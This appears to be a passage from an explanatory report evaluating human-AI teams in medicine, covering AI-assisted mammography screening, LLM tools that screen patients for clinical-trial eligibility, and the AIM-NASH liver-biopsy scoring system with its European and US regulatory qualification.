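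PRAIM also recorded what the radiologists and the AI each added. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software showed an alert marking the suspicious area. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The software also marked 154,891 mammograms in the AI group as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about six among the other women.

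Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI marked as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower. This is close to a direct estimate of the effect of oversight for these mammograms. Human review found a few more cancers but also caused many false alarms.

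The calculation may understate the value of careful review, because the "normal" label may have made radiologists less attentive. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms marked as normal and 30 seconds on unmarked ones. The calculation also excludes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

### How rarely researchers measure patients' outcomes

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Most were about diagnosis, and researchers usually measured accuracy or speed. Only four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions, where effects on patients should be easiest to look for, measured patients' clinical outcomes.

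Even those four have little in common. One, a randomised trial of decision support for asthma, counted patients' attacks. Another followed the introduction of a sepsis alert and included deaths among its measures. The other two were about imaging the heart's arteries and planning operations with augmented reality. Pooling their results would not show whether AI advice in general keeps patients alive.

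The review classed the findings of 121 of the 140 studies (86%) as positive. But a study could count as positive because clinicians worked faster or liked the system, and Strong and colleagues warn against reading the figure as an estimate of clinical benefit. The Kenyan trial, for example, would be a clear success if judged by its notes, but it found no significant difference in its main outcome.

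### The missing AI-only arm

Suppose a future trial finds that treatment fails in 20 of every 1,000 patients whose clinicians work alone and in 16 of every 1,000 whose clinicians have an AI. This would show that the AI helps, but not whether the clinicians' review of its advice helps, because the trial had no group in which the same advice took effect unreviewed. The review prevented nine failures per 1,000 patients if there would have been 25 without it, but caused four if there would have been only 12.

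Measuring this oversight effect requires a third arm, in which the AI's output takes effect without a clinician's approval. Of the 67 diagnostic studies in the review that compared clinicians with and without AI, 36 also reported results for the AI alone. Testing the AI alone is fairly easy with stored images, since nobody acts on its output. Neither the Kenyan trial nor MASAI had an AI-only arm. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial provides evidence about the value of a second reader but not of the first.

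An AI-only arm would be hard to create for AI Consult because someone has to examine the patient and type the findings, and the AI mainly comments on decisions the officer has already made. Researchers could let some recommendations take effect automatically, such as blood test orders, and compare the results with those when officers approve each order. An ethics committee would be much less likely to allow this for prescriptions.

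A trial of this kind could also include a group of officers who receive a reminder, generated without AI, to check their notes. Some of the improvement with AI Consult may come from getting busy clinicians to recheck their work.

Breast screening is a more promising place for an AI-only arm. A programme could randomly assign mammograms that its software marks as normal to either one radiologist or no human reading, then count interval cancers in both groups. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer for every 7,700 mammograms marked as normal, so few women would lose an early diagnosis, and many would avoid a needless recall. Because such cancers are so rare, the trial would have to be very large, and the women would need to know that a radiologist might never look at their images.

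## Do human-AI teams improve the running of clinical trials?

In a clinical trial, staff read patients' records to find people who can join, pathologists read biopsies to see whether a drug has worked, and committees of physicians read hospital files to decide what happened to a patient. In each of these tasks, an AI can do a first reading and a person can confirm it. The evidence is best for recruitment, where a randomised trial compared staff with and without an AI, and for liver biopsies, where European and US regulators have accepted an AI tool.

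### Checking records against the entry criteria

A database search can find patients with a diagnosis code for heart failure, but doctors often record symptoms only in their notes, so someone has to read them. According to CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026), manual screening takes about two hours per cancer patient, and fewer than 5% of adults with cancer take part in a trial.

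RECTIFIER, a tool developed at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, uses an LLM to read patients' notes. Researchers turn each of a trial's entry criteria into a question, such as whether the patient has symptoms of heart failure. The software searches the patient's notes for relevant passages and gives them to the LLM, which answers the question. If the answers fit the criteria, a staff member briefly checks the chart for anything that would rule the patient out.

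In an early test with GPT-4, RECTIFIER was 97.9% to 100% accurate on each of 13 criteria, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained staff, according to the review *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*. Even with 99% accuracy on each criterion and independent errors, a model would get all 13 right for only 88% of eligible patients and wrongly exclude the rest. Staff can't recover those patients, because they check only the charts that the software passes.

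### A randomised comparison with manual screening

Unlu and colleagues tested RECTIFIER while recruiting for a heart failure trial. They randomly assigned 4,476 patients to AI-assisted or manual screening for a set period, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. Staff then phoned the eligible patients without knowing which method had found them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment* gives the size of each group.

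| | AI with staff check | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |

This is clear evidence of augmentation in finding eligible patients. The evidence on enrolment is weaker because so few people joined. Based on the counts, the enrolment rate was 1.8 times as high with AI as without it, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just above 1 to about 3.

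The AI helped by finding more people to phone rather than people who were more willing to join. About 7.6% of eligible patients in the AI group enrolled, compared with 6.7% in the manual group. Because more than 90% of eligible patients in both groups did not enroll, trial staff who still recruit too slowly after adopting such a tool should look at why people decline or can't be reached.

The study measured speed more than judgement. Staff working alone may have misjudged some eligible patients, or may not have reached their charts in time. Lead author Ozan Unlu estimates that AI could almost halve the time it takes to fill a trial. That would be true if the difference persisted and the hospitals did not run out of eligible patients.

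The study also can't show what the staff check contributed, because no group went straight from the AI's list to the phone call. Including such a group would be fairly safe if staff confirmed each patient's eligibility before enrolment. Three of the researchers, including Unlu, report owning shares in a company called AIwithCare, so it would be valuable for an independent team to repeat the study at other hospitals.

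### TrialGPT and other screening systems

An earlier system, TrialGPT, also judges patients criterion by criterion. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a review, reports that TrialGPT was right on 87.3% of criteria and cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study. The review also notes that nobody has shown the same gains in routine work.

*Translating evidence into practice* describes a later test of an adapted version of TrialGPT. Of the 55 patients screened, 11 were eligible. TrialGPT found nine of them and manual screening found four. TrialGPT also wrongly judged three ineligible patients to be eligible, while manual screening did so for one. If staff had checked TrialGPT's list of 12 and removed those three, the team would have found nine eligible patients with no false matches. This is a plausible way to combine the two methods, but the researchers only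 compared them and did not test them together. With only 11 eligible patients, the figures are also very imprecise.

Missed patients seem to be a general weakness. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, a meta-analysis, found a pooled sensitivity of 80% for identifying details in patients' records that match a trial's criteria. A trial with thousands of candidates can miss one in five and still fill its places, but a trial for a rare disease may not be able to, so its staff should also read at least a sample of the records the AI rejects.

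*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* proposes a different division of labour for early cancer trials. The software sorts patients into eligible, not eligible and ambiguous, and emails the investigator when information is missing or unclear. An LLM extracts any new facts from the reply and passes them to a set of rules that reclassifies the patient. The investigator therefore spends her time on the cases where her input is most likely to change the result, but she never sees patients whom the software confidently misclassifies. Its developers tested it only on invented cases.

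A conference report from an eye clinic gives some further support for AI screening in practice. *ASRS 2026* (Ophthalmology Times, 2026) reports that a platform that checks charts and images increased the number of patients randomised into retina trials by 37.5% and cut screening failures by 13%. Fewer failures would spare patients visits and tests for a trial they cannot join. But the result comes from one practice, whose patients and trials may be unusual.

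### Does faster screening change who takes part?

Using an LLM to find patients for trials could favor some patients over others, because it can only match what somebody has written down. Patients who see the same doctors regularly have fuller notes than those who move between clinics, so an AI may find them more easily. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* also points out that developers built and tested systems such as TrialGPT mainly on records in English. But staff who are short of time may skip the longest charts, which belong to the sickest patients, while software can read them all.

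Unlu and colleagues found no significant differences in race, gender or ethnicity between the patients enrolled by each method. This is only slightly reassuring, because one group had 35 patients and the other had 19. If women made up 50% of one group and 25% of the other, a comparison of that size would more likely than not miss the difference. A larger study could compare all the patients each method found eligible, which would also separate the effect of the screening from patients' decisions about joining.

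### Why pathologists disagree about liver biopsies

Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly NASH) is a liver disease in which fat build-up leads to inflammation and scarring. Trials test drugs by comparing biopsies from before and after treatment. A pathologist scores fat and inflammation from 0 to 3 each, and ballooning, the swelling of damaged liver cells, from 0 to 2. She also grades the scarring, or fibrosis, from 0 (none) to 4 (cirrhosis).

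These scores divide gradual changes into steps, so many biopsies fall near a boundary. Pathologists also differ in what they count. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes a test in which three liver specialists looked at the same 160 small areas of tissue. One saw ballooned cells in 44% of them, another in 57.5% and the third in 69%. The third counted a type of cell that the other two did not regard as ballooned.

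In another test, pairs of pathologists gave the same biopsy the same score 70% of the time for fat, 62% for fibrosis, 56% for ballooning and 45% for inflammation. Pathologists still disagree with each other after training, and often disagree with their own earlier scores. Trials therefore usually pay for two or three experts to read each biopsy.

### How AIM-NASH proposes a score

AIM-NASH, which its developer PathAI now calls AIM-MASH, is an AI system meant to let one pathologist replace that panel. The first part labels each pixel of the scanned biopsy as fat, inflammation, a ballooned cell, scar tissue or something else. Its developers trained this part on more than 116,000 annotations by 76 pathologists. The second part learned from ten pathologists how to turn the resulting map into scores.

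Because the ten pathologists disagreed, the developers had the model estimate during training how high or low each one tended to score. In use, the model leaves out these individual tendencies and gives only the score the pathologists have in common. This is a better way to learn from experts who disagree than averaging their answers, but it cannot remove a tendency that all ten share.

The pathologist checks that the biopsy is good enough to score and looks for signs of other diseases. She then sees the AI's scores, with coloured overlays if she wants them, and accepts or rejects each one.

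The main validation study used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Two experts set the reference standard, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows agreement with that reference as weighted kappa, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The last column comes from an earlier study that tested the AI alone on about 600 other biopsies.

| Feature | Pathologists alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
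|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Pathologists using AIM-NASH were clearly closer to the reference on inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which people disagree most. They were no closer on fat or fibrosis.

The European Medicines Agency recognised that a comparison with individual pathologists is also too easy a test for a tool meant to replace a panel. In an additional analysis, the consensus of three pathologists agreed with the reference slightly better than one pathologist with AIM-NASH did, but the difference was within the 0.1 that the developers had set as acceptable. The strongest case for the tool is therefore that it does roughly as well as a panel with far less of the experts' time.

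AIM-NASH is also more consistent than people. When three laboratories scanned the same slides, it gave the same score 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the feature. Consistency alone proves little, since software could simply give every biopsy the same score, but AIM-NASH's agreement is also at least as good as an individual pathologist's.

### What the pathologist can change

The last two columns of the table are almost the same, so they show no sign that the pathologist's review made the scores more accurate. Small differences between the columns mean nothing because the scores come from different biopsies.

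One reason may be the rule for rejecting a score. If the pathologist's own score is within one point of the AI's, the AI's score stands. If they differ by two points or more, the biopsy goes to a second pathologist, and if the two pathologists still disagree, the first one's score is final. The rule keeps each pathologist's habits out of the results. Rejections have so far been very rare.

But many of these trials count a patient as improved if fibrosis falls by one stage, so a pathologist who sees stage 2 where the AI sees stage 3 cannot correct a difference that can decide the outcome. This does little harm if the AI makes the same errors in both groups. It would be more serious if a drug changed how the tissue looks, for example by clearing the fat, and this led the AI to underestimate fibrosis in treated livers. The drug would then seem to work better than it does, and the reviewers would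 have to accept the scores.

### The regulators' conditions

The European Medicines Agency qualified AIM-NASH in early 2025, so any company can use it as the agency has described. Companies may use it in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials to help decide who enters and whether the treatment worked. A qualified liver pathologist must review every biopsy, and the laboratory must use one particular model of scanner. The agency also advises companies to check whether the drug's effect looks different when rejected biopsies keep the AI's score.

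The qualification covers only the locked version. Europe has no procedure for updating a qualified tool, so a company that tests a drug with the tool must document even minor changes to it when applying for the drug's approval. A major change, such as retraining on a lot of new data, might require a new qualification. This is much less convenient than the FDA's change control plans for medical devices, but locking the model helps in a trial that lasts several years, because biopsies from before and after treatment would no longer be comparable if the model changed halfway through.

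The evidence also has gaps that the developer has promised to monitor. Fewer than 1% of the biopsies in the main study had no fibrosis, and all the validation data came from the United States.

The FDA (2025) followed in December, making AIM-NASH the first AI tool it has qualified for drug development. It based the decision on evidence that pathologists using the tool agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists do without it. The FDA states that pathologists are "fully responsible for final interpretation". If US trials use the one-point rule, pathologists will be responsible even for scores they disagreed with but could not change.

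### How better scoring can make a trial smaller

Suppose a drug truly improves the liver in 30% of patients and a placebo in 15%. If the scoring is wrong for 20% of patients, whether or not they improved, the trial will record an improvement in 38% of the drug group (24% correctly and 14% wrongly) and 29% of the placebo group. The difference has shrunk from 15 points to 9. In general:

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

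A smaller difference takes more patients to detect. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting it, the approximate number in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares recorded as improved.

| Patients scored wrongly | Improved on drug | Improved on placebo | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15% | 118 |
| 10% | 34% | 22% | 216 |
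| 20% | 38% | 29% | 428 |

Cutting the errors from 20% to 10% halves the size of the trial. Fewer patients would have to undergo biopsies or take a placebo, and the company would get its answer sooner.

Whether AIM-NASH lets a trial enroll fewer patients depends on the outcome measured and on what the tool replaces. One common outcome is disease resolution, which is judged from ballooning and inflammation. In the study of the AI alone, its kappa with the reference on this outcome was 0.60, compared with 0.32 for individual pathologists. A trial that measures resolution and would otherwise rely on one pathologist could therefore be considerably smaller. There is less reason to expect a reduction in trials that measure fibrosis, and using the tool in place of a panel of three might save only the pathologists' time.

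### Deciding what happened to a patient

In large trials, a committee of physicians reads hospital files to decide, for example, whether a patient's admission was due to heart failure. This is called adjudication. Two physicians often read each file separately, and a third settles any disagreement. An AI could replace one of the first two.

Whether that works depends on when the physician sees the AI's answer. For example, if the AI and each physician are right 90% of the time and make independent errors, a physician who judges 1,000 files without seeing the AI's answers will disagree with it on 180. Those files go to another physician. The final answers contain 28 errors, the same as if a second physician had replaced the AI, but physicians do 1,180 readings instead of 2,180.

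Now suppose the physician sees the AI's answer first and therefore adopts it in half of the cases where she would have disagreed. Only 90 files go to another physician, and the agreement between physician and AI rises from 82% to 91%. But errors more than double, to 64, because she accepts 45 of the AI's mistakes that she would have caught. In a trial that compared the two versions by agreement rate or speed, the worse one would score better.

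Extracting data from records raises the same issue. The study of hospital quality measures that Poursoltan and colleagues cite examined who was right when the AI and the staff disagreed, but this does not show how well staff would do if they could see the AI's answer. Measuring that would require a three-group comparison on the same records.

### Faster trials and better drugs

Faster recruitment shortens only part of a trial. If enrolling patients takes a year and each is then treated for a year, halving the recruitment time cuts the total from 24 months to 18. This benefits patients if the drug works and saves money if it doesn't, but it doesn't make the result more accurate.

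Some evidence suggests that more consistent scoring makes trial results more accurate. The European Medicines Agency considered published studies that used AIM-NASH to rescore biopsies from finished trials, and concluded that the results became clearer without becoming biased. Less random error in the scores would make the difference between drug and placebo clearer, but so would an AI that misread treated livers in the drug's favour. A clearer result is therefore not enough to show that the new scores are more accurate.

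A stronger test is whether the scores predict which patients later develop cirrhosis, need a transplant or die. The validation studies instead measured agreement with expert pathologists, who can agree on a score that predicts little about a patient's future. Villa, Eadie and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI-based augmentation of oncology clinical trials* that AI in cancer trials still needs rigorous prospective validation.

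None of these studies shows that a human-AI team produced a better drug. The screening tools and AIM-NASH are used after chemists have chosen the molecule, so they cannot improve it. They could improve decisions about which drugs to approve, since a trial with less scoring error is less likely to miss a useful drug. Showing that would require comparing the decisions that companies or regulators reach with each method, then following the patients to see which decisions were right.
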